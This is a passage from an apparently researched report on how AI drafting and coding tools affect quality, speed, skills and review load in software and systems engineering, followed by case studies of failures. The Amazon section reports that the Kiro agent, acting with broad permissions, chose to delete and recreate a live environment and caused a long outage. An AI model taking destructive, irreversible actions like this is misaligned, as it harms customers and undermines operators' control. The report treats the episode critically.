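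*Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that students using an LLM found more defects than people working by hand, a more useful result for a project than higher ratings. The researchers gave master's students an hour to write tests for a Java library with 37 planted defects. Thirty of the students used an LLM, most often ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot. The researchers compared them with 48 people who had done the same task without one in an experiment published in 2012.

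| Average per person | With an LLM | By hand, in the earlier experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 59.3 | 27.1 |
| Defects found | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| False alarms | 5.1 | 2.7 |

The LLM users found more defects, with only slightly more false alarms per defect (about 0.8, compared with 0.7 by hand). Together, the LLM users found 33 distinct defects, compared with 24 in the earlier group. However, one student mistakenly wrote 31 tests for the standard Java library, and none of them ran any of the code under test.

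The design was favourable because students had the library's documentation but not its source code, so they could not simply write tests that confirmed the faulty code.

The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because more than a decade separates the groups. Students in 2025 may have had better training or testing tools, apart from the LLM. Three students also withheld their data, and Ramler and colleagues acknowledge that poor performers may have been more likely to do so. To reduce this problem, they compared the ten best people in each group. The ten using an LLM together found 31 defects, and the ten working by hand found 24. A better comparison group could reduce the LLM users' advantage, but the result is still a counterexample to any claim that AI generally makes people worse at finding faults.

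### Trials of developers' speed

Time savings have varied even more than quality. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The 16 developers had an average of five years' experience with the mature projects they worked on. The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each of 246 tasks, and the developers mainly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

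The developers took 19% longer to complete the tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%. After the trial they still estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, so a survey of them would have shown a large saving.

METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published results in February 2026. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part.

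| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear saving. METR also considers the new data unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was banned. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. METR thinks the true saving is likely to be larger than the estimates and that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026.

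Some of this selection had already affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown was therefore measured on tasks that developers were willing to submit, using tools from early 2025, and should not be treated as a current estimate.

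Trials with set tasks avoid this problem because participants cannot choose what to leave out. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) cites an experiment with 96 engineers at Google, in which a task took 96 minutes with AI and 114 without, a saving of about 16%. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes another experiment at ANZ Bank, where people completed programming exercises 42.3% faster with AI. But participants in a set exercise don't have the advantage of already knowing the project. The developers in METR's first trial already knew their projects, which may be one reason AI helped them less.

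None of these experiments measured time saved in systems engineering. An engineer revising R-12 may spend most of the day asking plant staff about the inspector's letter, and faster drafting would shorten only the rest of the work.

### Learning a new skill and understanding the result

Reviewers of AI output need to know the subject well enough to spot errors. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people still acquire that knowledge when AI helps with the work. The researchers randomly divided 52 developers into two groups and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. One group had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

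The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. In its account of the trial, Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported Shen through a fellowship, gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, but its chart shows about 65% for the group without AI. The discrepancy is small compared with the main result, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the harm.

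The average times were about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, a difference too small to show a real saving. However, four of the 26 people without AI failed to finish the second task in time, while everyone with AI finished it. The largest gap in the quiz was on debugging, the skill most useful for finding faults in generated code. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them more.

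Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Left all the code to the AI | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
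| Started with questions, then left the code to the AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to debug or check | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Participants chose their own approach, and the groups are tiny. People who ask good questions may already be better learners, so the table does not prove that a manager could raise scores by telling everyone to ask such questions. It does suggest that the type of use matters as well as the amount, and an experiment could test this by assigning people to each approach.

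A quiz straight after the task cannot show whether the gap lasts. The trial also did not measure loss of an existing skill, since nobody knew the library beforehand. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring that loss, because it tested people on logic puzzles without AI before and after a phase in which they could request help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was no longer available. This is only an association, because people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern across learning experiments, in which people did better work with assistance but their ability afterwards was flat or lower. It cautions that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

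*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people understand what they have just made. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe with one of two tools based on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the code directly. The other was a chatbot that could supply only short, generic examples, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

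The students with the agent built the game faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When they then had to add features using only the limited chatbot, they did little better than the other group, despite starting from better code. The study had no group without AI, so it compares two ways of using AI and cannot measure its total effect.

Students who reviewed the agent's changes more carefully tended to show better understanding. Those who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who accepted them automatically by sending another request. The careful reviewers also tended to have stronger backgrounds, and even they scored lower on average than the students who used the chatbot. Some students said they saw no need to review the code because they could see the game working. An engineer may likewise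 see no need to review a generated test that passes.

### The effects by experience and by task

Inexperienced people often gain the most in output. In the ANZ Bank experiment, people less proficient in Python saved the most time. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students with weak backgrounds produced games as accurate as those of stronger students when both used the agent, but their understanding remained weaker. A lead engineer who receives two equally good drafts may therefore be unable to tell which author could defend the choice of a 120-millisecond valve.

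Experience does not necessarily protect against this loss. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and those without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. None of them knew the particular library. An engineer with 20 years in aircraft software may be in the same position on a first steam-vessel project.

People who already know the subject seem to gain less speed from AI assistance. The developers in METR's study were slower with early-2025 AI tools on projects they knew well. In Garcia and colleagues' experiment, students who knew more about requirements took longer on the AI-assisted task, apparently because they were correcting the draft. Those corrections may be worth the extra time, but a manager who rewards only fast drafts would discourage them.

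The type of task probably matters at least as much as experience. Ramler's students and Broccia's students both used ChatGPT to look for faults, with opposite results. Differences in feedback may explain this. When a test fails, the tester can compare the failure with the documentation, but someone who misses a contradiction while inspecting requirements gets no such signal. No experiment here varied feedback alone, so other explanations are possible.

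The evidence favours having a junior engineer on the controller project use AI to draft tests from R-12, provided that the engineer investigates each failure and can explain the expected results. It is much less favourable to giving the same engineer an AI-generated list of faults at the start of a requirements inspection. Reading the specification first would at least let the engineer decide where to look before seeing the list.

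## Workplace data and surveys on time saved

Most experiments are too short to measure how much time AI saves engineers who use it to draft requirements and tests over months of real work, after accounting for review and later corrections. Company records and surveys cover longer periods, but the savings they report often don't subtract the time spent checking.

### What a net saving includes

A fair comparison needs more than the time it takes to produce a draft:

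net saving = manual hours − (prompting hours + review hours) − extra cost of missed errors

The manual hours include reviewing the handwritten version. The last term compares the errors that slip through in each case:

extra cost = (errors missed in AI draft − errors missed in manual draft) × hours per missed error

Suppose writing the requirements for a pressure controller takes 10 hours by hand. (All the numbers here are invented.) With AI, the engineers spend 1 hour prompting and 4 hours reviewing, which saves 5 hours. But the AI draft contains two serious errors and the manual draft contains one, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors in each. On average, they miss 0.2 errors in the AI draft and 0.1 in the manual one. If each missed error takes 40 hours to fix, the AI draft needs an average of 4 more hours of fixes, which reduces the net saving to 1 hour.

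Forty hours is a reasonable assumption for correcting a missed error. Cheng and colleagues quote an estimate, attributed to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that requirement defects cost five to ten times as much to correct when found late as when found in the requirements phase. At that ratio, a 4-hour correction would take 20 to 40 hours. The estimate is for software, and replacing valves already installed in several factories could cost far more. The saving in the example disappears if each missed error takes 50 hours to correct.

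The calculation can also favour AI. If the AI draft had one serious error and the manual draft had two, the net saving would be 9 hours.

The measured saving also depends on whose hours are counted. Suppose the 10 manual hours consist of 8 for the author and 2 for the reviewer, and that with AI the author spends 1 hour and the reviewer 4. A survey of authors would show a saving of 7 hours per document but omit the reviewer's 2 extra hours.

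### Figures reported by firms

One of the largest published savings comes from drug regulation, which, like systems engineering, requires long, formal documents. According to *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), a tool called AutoIND cut the time to draft applications for trials of new drugs by about 97%. At that rate, 10 hours of drafting would take 18 minutes. But the figure covers only the first draft, and experts still had to correct the terminology and check that the document was complete. If that took 8 hours, the tool would save less than 2 hours overall.

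Savings reported for software work are much smaller, including three quoted in *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025).

| Who reported it | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capgemini Research Institute | 7% to 18% higher productivity across software development | The institute's estimate for whole organisations |
| DefineX, a consultancy | About 10% of working time | Survey |
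| DX, which sells a platform for tracking developers' work | 3.6 hours per developer per week | The company's own data |

Giray and colleagues quote all three without a measured baseline or a separate figure for checking and rework. The three also cover software development in general, so they don't show how much time AI saves on a requirement or a test.

The DX figure is 9% of a 40-hour week, close to the DefineX result. Both figures could still be wrong, because people are not good at judging how much time they save. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and Giray and colleagues note that most productivity claims rely on such impressions.

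A survey conducted from May to November 2025 drew 204 software practitioners from 38 countries. About 80% used generative AI regularly, and many reported finishing work sooner. Respondents also listed the effort of checking its output among the main difficulties. Most of their organisations had no objective measure of productivity or quality, so those organisations could not have calculated a net saving.

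Time saved on tests is especially easy to mismeasure. A team may generate 50 tests in a few minutes, but counting tests written per hour leaves out the time spent investigating failures.

In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), only 22% of respondents said that the return on AI had met or exceeded their expectations. The other 78% were not necessarily disappointed, since some may not know whether it had. The respondents work in fields such as IT audit and cybersecurity, not systems engineering.

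### Surveys of engineers on use, trust and checking

*Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE* (Hess, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, run from November 2024 to March 2025, of requirements practitioners' use of generative AI. About 130 people started the questionnaire and 57 finished it. Among those who answered, 66% had used AI to write or model requirements, 39% to validate them and 14% to manage them, which includes keeping trace links up to date.

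Respondents mentioned time savings more often than any other benefit for gathering requirements, and often mentioned them for writing requirements too. They also complained that they had to review the output because it contained invented or oversimplified content, and some said this review could waste time. When asked to choose the main threats, they most often picked invented content and over-reliance.

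Hess and colleagues warn that these results are perceptions rather than measurements. The sample was mostly European, and more than half the respondents worked in IT or software. The researchers recruited partly through an AI special interest group's social media accounts, which probably attracted people who already liked the technology.

Perceived usefulness can mislead. Respondents rated AI as useful and largely harmless for finding unclear or incomplete requirements, but in the tests by Shefa and colleagues, LLMs almost always missed requirements that were unnecessary or incorrect. Both results can be right, because an engineer who gets ten good comments about wording will probably call the tool useful and may never learn that it missed a wrong pressure limit.

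For systems engineers, the available evidence is mainly expert judgement. Szajnfarber, McDermott and Sitterle, from the Systems Engineering Research Center, a US research network, reviewed their community's work in INCOSE's *INSIGHT* (2026). They report that using AI to turn plain-language descriptions into formal system models can speed up the work by orders of magnitude, but they give no hours or baseline. They are less positive about generated requirements and concepts of operations, where first drafts can help but often lack so much context that they need significant rework, "which requires more (not less) expertise to do well".

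AI may therefore save time for some engineers and add work for others. A junior engineer might save a day of writing while a senior engineer, one of only two on the project, spends an extra afternoon on corrections. Szajnfarber and colleagues also observe that organisations in general have adopted AI widely but still get limited value from it. They think this won't change until organisations redesign the work around the tools.

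The profession has at least recognised the lack of data. INCOSE slides from 2025 include a survey of AI risks and a template for comparing the benefits and costs of possible projects.

According to Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI But Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026), 71% of the US engineers surveyed said that AI saves time, but only 9% said that it improves accuracy, and 6% trusted its results without verification. Poulsen, Guertler and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on AI across the V-model, and the barriers they identified include trust, missing data and the difficulty of explaining a model's output.

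Low trust does not guarantee thorough checking. In the survey reported by Allwork.Space, 52% of engineers said they check AI output with a quick manual calculation, and 29% said they compare it with textbooks or manuals. A quick calculation could show that the controller's sensor, processor and valve need 180 milliseconds in total, but not that the inspector has lowered the pressure limit to 9 bar. These answers are also self-reported, and engineers may check less under deadline pressure.

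### A software company that doubled its output

Software developers leave a detailed record of their work, so researchers can measure changes directly instead of relying on surveys. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a public goal in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of merged, or accepted, pull requests within 12 months. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

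The company reached its goal in the tenth month. However, code review had changed considerably along the way.

| Measure | Before | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

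The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved most of the extra ones without comment.

The number of pull requests without human review rose more than the percentages suggest. Originally, 89 of every 100 pull requests had a human review and 11 had none. For every 100 at the start there were later 310, and the reviewed share had fallen to 68%, so about 99 had none, nine times as many.

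AI accounted for only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and accounted for company-wide trends by comparing them with developers whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Other methods put the average gain after adoption between about 14% and 42%, and the lowest estimates are not statistically significant.

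The company had also made the number of pull requests a target, which gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller ones. They do not seem to have done so, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers worked slightly more days, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The study does not measure net hours saved. The researchers tracked how long pull requests waited and how many each reviewer handled, but not how long reviewers spent reading them. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. Rework is also hard to separate from new work. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones created with AI.

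Two measures showed no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. The second measure is rough because He and colleagues could not tell whether a fix concerned the same files. Neither measure would catch a fault that stays hidden for a year. Meanwhile, spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

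### From more code to more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, to see how much of the extra code written with AI reached users. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because a developer from the week of adoption might have been using AI privately.

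The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work on their own. The effect of adopting all of them shrank steadily across the stages of work, from writing code to finishing the product.

| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting AI (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
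| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Some of this gap may matter less than it seems to, because AI tends to produce long code, which inflates the first row, and a single release can contain more features than before. But Demirer and colleagues also found no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months across four large app stores, even though developers published more of them.

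They attribute the pattern to the stages that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. Zero means that it can't be replaced at all, and a high number means that the two are nearly interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for AI output and human effort. If both inputs have equal weight, a standard formula gives:

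output = (½ × AI output⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

When both inputs are 1, the result is 1. If AI output doubles and human effort stays the same, the result rises only to about 1.21, and no amount of AI output can raise it above 1.26. This example assumes equal weights for simplicity, but it shows why faster drafting soon stops helping if the next stage doesn't change.

### How far the software results apply to systems engineering

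The direction of these results probably applies to systems engineering better than their size does. The pressure controller's engineers still have to run the test on a rig, however quickly they wrote the procedure. Demirer and colleagues caution that their figures may not apply outside software, and their data exclude software that companies build for internal use.

He and colleagues found another reason to expect smaller gains in long-lived products. AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories started since 2022, but the estimated gain in older ones was only 12% and could have been due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, many engineered systems stay in service for decades, and their documents refer to decisions that only a few people remember.

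Software teams can also automate much more of their checking than systems engineers can. Compilers and tests can catch errors within seconds, so a company can leave some routine changes to automated checks and undo a bad one later. No such check catches a wrong valve opening pressure in a requirement, and the supplier may have built 200 valves before anyone notices.

However, documents take up a larger share of the work in systems engineering than in most software projects. A team that spends months writing a 500-page safety case could gain more from faster drafting than a team whose code was already quick to write. Neither study can show whether this is true, because none of the participants wrote safety cases.

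### How cheap documents shift work to reviewers

*Generative AI in Software Engineering*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes what may happen when documents take almost no effort to produce. Projects used to lack documentation, but a team can now generate specifications, test plans and manuals faster than anyone can read them. The institute calls the result a "knowledge landfill", in which some documents are wrong from the start, others go out of date, and all look equally professional. The article is an expert's account without measurements, but its prediction about review closely matches what He and colleagues later measured.

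A team might generate a manual, a training guide, a maintenance plan and two summaries for the pressure controller, all repeating its 10 bar limit. If the limit drops to 9 bar, somebody has to correct five documents instead of one. If they miss one, a technician may well use that copy. Fraunhofer IESE recommends keeping a few master documents and deriving the others from them, which reduces the number of places where a wrong figure can remain.

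AI drafting can produce more documents than reviewers have time to check. In the invented example, a manually written document needs 2 hours of review and an AI draft needs 4. Without AI, the team wrote eight documents a week, which took 16 hours to review. With AI, it produces 16 a week, which take 64 hours. If the reviewers have only 40 hours a week, they can finish ten documents, and the backlog grows by six every week. After ten weeks, 60 documents are waiting, which is six weeks of review work.

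Having authors use their spare time to check drafts may not solve the problem, because they are badly placed to notice assumptions that seemed reasonable to them when they prompted the model. Junior authors may not know enough to check the draft at all. To keep up with 16 documents a week, reviewers have to spend 2.5 hours on each instead of 4. Fraunhofer IESE expects overloaded reviewers to skim or "rubber-stamp" documents, so that the review still formally takes place but no longer controls quality.

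A small drop in the share of errors reviewers catch can outweigh all the time saved on drafting. Suppose reviewers still spend 4 hours on each AI draft but catch only 80% of its errors, perhaps because they are tired or the wording is convincing. They now miss 0.4 serious errors per AI draft, compared with 0.1 in a manual one. At 40 hours per missed error, the extra 0.3 errors add 12 hours of work, which turns the 5-hour saving into a 7-hour loss. Reviewers would have to catch almost 89% of the errors to break even.

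If the reviewers cut their time to 2.5 hours and still caught 80% of the errors, the team's timesheets would show a saving of 6.5 hours per document, up from 5. Once repair time is counted, the project would lose 5.5 hours per document. The timesheets would not show this loss, because repairs come months later and probably appear under another budget.

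## Reported failures and pressure to go faster

Errors that reviewers miss sometimes become public because a reader complains, a service stops or somebody leaks a memo. Letters, company statements and news reports document four recent cases from Australia and the United States in enough detail to examine them, but the amount of established harm varies.

| Organisation | Use of AI | What the evidence establishes |
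|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia | Shortening a court summary and formatting citations in an assurance report | Errors reached the client and the public |
| Amazon | Changing live systems and advising engineers | Outages happened, but Amazon disputes AI's part in them |
| US nuclear developers and the Department of Energy | Drafting licensing documents | Developers found a weakness in the tool, and critics object to the plan |
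| US Department of Transportation | Drafting safety regulations | Staff and outside experts object to the plan |

### Invented references in Deloitte's assurance report

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to examine the computer system behind its welfare compliance rules. Deloitte had to suggest improvements and check the system's code against legislation and policy, which is a form of verification. The final report was dated 4 July 2025.

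Deloitte described its use of AI in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance (2025) later released. The employment department had agreed to one use, analysing code with a ChatGPT-based tool on its own cloud system. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool running GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, for two "publishing related tasks". These were to shorten a summary of a Federal Court case, and to complete the report's citations and format them to match a style guide.

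Deloitte's staff were supposed to check the results. According to the letter, the whole team had been trained on the technology's limits and the need to compare its output with the sources. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

A welfare academic noticed suspect references in the report, and on 22 August 2025 a journalist sent a list of them to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), which has since published the email and its later correspondence with Deloitte. The report cited two books by Lisa Burton Crawford that she never wrote, one of them on five pages. A journal article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. The report cited a real article by Terry Carney with the right journal, year and issue but the wrong title.

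Correcting that title would not have fixed the citation. Deloitte cited Carney to support a recommendation about software design, "defining core architectural principles to ensure modularity", but according to the journalist's email, the article argues against excessive conditions in social security. A trace link has the same fault if it points to a real test that checks the wrong behaviour.

Deloitte's first account of the errors was too narrow. HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that on the day of the enquiry, the firm told the department that the problems affected only the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist questioned the report's citations of court cases, in an email included in another release by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the errors included an invented quotation from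 a Federal Court judgment.

Deloitte also told the finance department that it had informed its client of the cause. The client replied that nobody had mentioned generative AI, and asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. Deloitte withdrew its statement on 12 September, according to HRD. Finance officials later told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had repaid the money and that they had learned of the errors from the press, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

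Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a full review of the report, and the firm sent a corrected version on 26 September. It maintains that the errors did not affect any finding or recommendation. Christopher Rudge, the University of Sydney academic who first exposed the references, was not convinced. He told reporters that Deloitte had replaced single invented references with five or more real ones, which suggests that the original claims had not come from a particular source. Deloitte could still be right about the findings based on its code analysis, which was separate work.

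The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the corrected *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another update on 3 February 2026. It gives no details, so the changes may have been minor.

As a result of the case, the finance department was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The government also planned contract clauses that would affect other suppliers, covering openness about AI and contractors' responsibility for their work whether or not they use AI, the Oberon Review reported.

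The most useful lesson for engineers is how harmless the tasks seemed. Deloitte had asked the tool to complete citations as well as format them, so the model could make up missing details. Searching a library catalogue for the book cited on five pages would have exposed the problem within minutes. A team that asks an LLM to "complete and tidy" the controller's compliance record runs the same risk, because the model may fill an empty cell with the number of a test report that doesn't exist.

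### Amazon's outages

Deloitte accepted that AI had produced its errors, but Amazon has mostly denied that AI caused its outages. The earlier dispute concerns Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing division, where engineers use Kiro, an AI coding tool that can make changes by itself. In December 2025 engineers let Kiro change a customer-facing system, and the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*.

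By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts, and a second person normally approves such changes. These two checks should have limited the damage, but Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not needed a second approval. The newspaper reported this, along with Amazon's reply, in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*.

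Amazon published a rebuttal saying that the "extremely limited event" affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to view their spending. The company blamed an engineer's access settings and argued that misconfigured access can cause trouble with any developer tool. That is a fair point, because an ordinary script with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment. However, an engineer can read a script before running it, whereas an AI agent chooses some of its steps as it runs. Broad permissions are therefore riskier with an agent, even if a person made the mistake of granting them.

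The newspaper's sources also described a second outage involving AI. In its reply to the Financial Times, Amazon denied only that this outage had affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later called the claim that the outage had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the outage was in another part of Amazon.

Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live production systems. The Stack pointed out that the company hadn't explained who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by an AI agent. The case also matters for engineering tools because IBM relies on permissions to control what AI assistants may do to requirements and tests, and the problem at AWS was with permissions.

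The later dispute concerns Amazon's shopping website, which had four high-severity incidents in a week in early March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). For six hours, shoppers could not check out, open their accounts or see prices. A briefing note for an engineering meeting described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed new uses of generative AI, for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", among the contributing factors, as quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The Financial Times reported that someone had deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from a document for the meeting.

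Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports Amazon's position that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its root cause was not AI-written code but an engineer acting on inaccurate advice. If the advice came from the AI tool, this would be a plain example of over-reliance, even though a person typed the faulty change.

In an email reported by the Financial Times, Amazon senior vice president Dave Treadwell proposed that senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. This would give experienced engineers a chance to catch bad suggestions before they reach the live website, but it would also add to the workload of the people who are hardest to replace. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that the meeting was a regular weekly review of operations.

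### AI drafts of nuclear licensing documents

A company that wants to build or run a nuclear plant in the United States must persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the plant is safe. The application includes long technical documents, and developers see a chance to save time on them. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a critical report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) quote the argument that engineers could use LLMs trained or run on past applications to draft new documents "more quickly, ready for review and refinement". Under this plan, the engineers would remain responsible for checking each draft before the NRC receives it.

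The US Department of Energy found a serious weakness when it tried such a tool. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing*, the tool did not always distinguish a quantity's safety limits from its operating range.

Suppose a pressure vessel normally runs between 6 and 8 bar and must never exceed 10. If a draft gives 8 bar as the safety limit, the plant may shut down for no reason. If it gives 10 bar as the top of the operating range, operators may run the vessel with no margin. All three numbers are genuine, so a reviewer who only checks that each one appears in the source documents would approve either draft.

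The department responded by planning a dedicated tool for recording and resolving discrepancies. It also wants a formal working group with the NRC, and expects that engineers may have to write source documents in a form that AI can read and cite correctly. Labelling every pressure as a limit or an operating value would also help human readers. But if the new review tool relies on a similar model, it may confuse limits with operating values in the same places.

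Critics want to stop such projects. The AI Now Institute, a research group, argues in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* that even tiny errors can undermine safety thresholds and lead to widespread radiation exposure. It cites evidence that LLMs often give inaccurate answers and overgeneralise scientific conclusions.

The objection is strongest when it concerns consequences. A wrong citation in a welfare report wastes money and damages trust, while a wrong limit in a reactor's safety analysis could contribute to an accident. The evidence on error rates is less direct. One study the institute cites, from 2024, measured short factual answers, which is a different task from drafting with a plant's own data. To justify a complete ban on safety grounds, critics would also need to show that engineers and AI together let more errors through than engineers alone, or that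 the errors are worse. Supporters have to show that neither is true, and a trial in which limits were confused with operating ranges doesn't support their case.

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's head AI scientist and a co-author of *Fission for Algorithms*, also raised a concern about presentation slides from the Department of Energy. She told the news site 404 Media, in comments the institute republished, that the slides described a more ambitious use of AI, including "the elimination of human intervention". The planned review tool suggests that the department still expects the drafts to be checked, but it does not show how much of that checking people would do.

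### The Department of Transportation's plan for safety rules

Engineers take some of their requirements from regulations, so an error in a regulation can affect many products. The US Department of Transportation writes rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. In January 2026 ProPublica, citing department records and interviews with six staff members, reported that the department planned to draft such rules with a version of Google's Gemini.

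More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration in December. The presenter entered a topic the audience suggested, and Gemini produced something that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public document announcing a planned regulation. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation. The equivalent in systems engineering would be a requirements document with an introduction and a rationale but no "shall" statements.

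Attendees remembered the presenter claiming that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Staff would do the rest, including catching invented content. One employee concluded that their jobs would be "to proofread this machine product". Proofreading would be a poor way to find a missing rule or an unsuitable limit.

Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules and warned that people would get hurt. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, thought trying the tools made sense, but with a lot of scepticism. The department did not answer ProPublica's request for comment.

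One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not published at the time. ProPublica reported no error in that draft and no injury from the plan. The case is therefore evidence of a disputed intention and of what officials wanted from the technology.

According to meeting notes that ProPublica reviewed, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that they did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said. He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for review by the White House's regulatory office, in 30 days. He thought Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft.

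These remarks show a senior official accepting lower quality in exchange for speed and volume, but not that anyone skipped a check on a particular rule. Thirty days may be enough for a short amendment, and later stages would remain. Ascher (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that an agency normally has to invite public comments before it issues a final rule, and that courts can examine the result.

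But final rules often run to hundreds of pages. At three minutes a page, reading a 300-page draft takes 15 hours, 45 times as long as Zerzan's 20 minutes. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. Producing more rules with fewer experts leaves less time to check each one, unless checking also becomes much faster.

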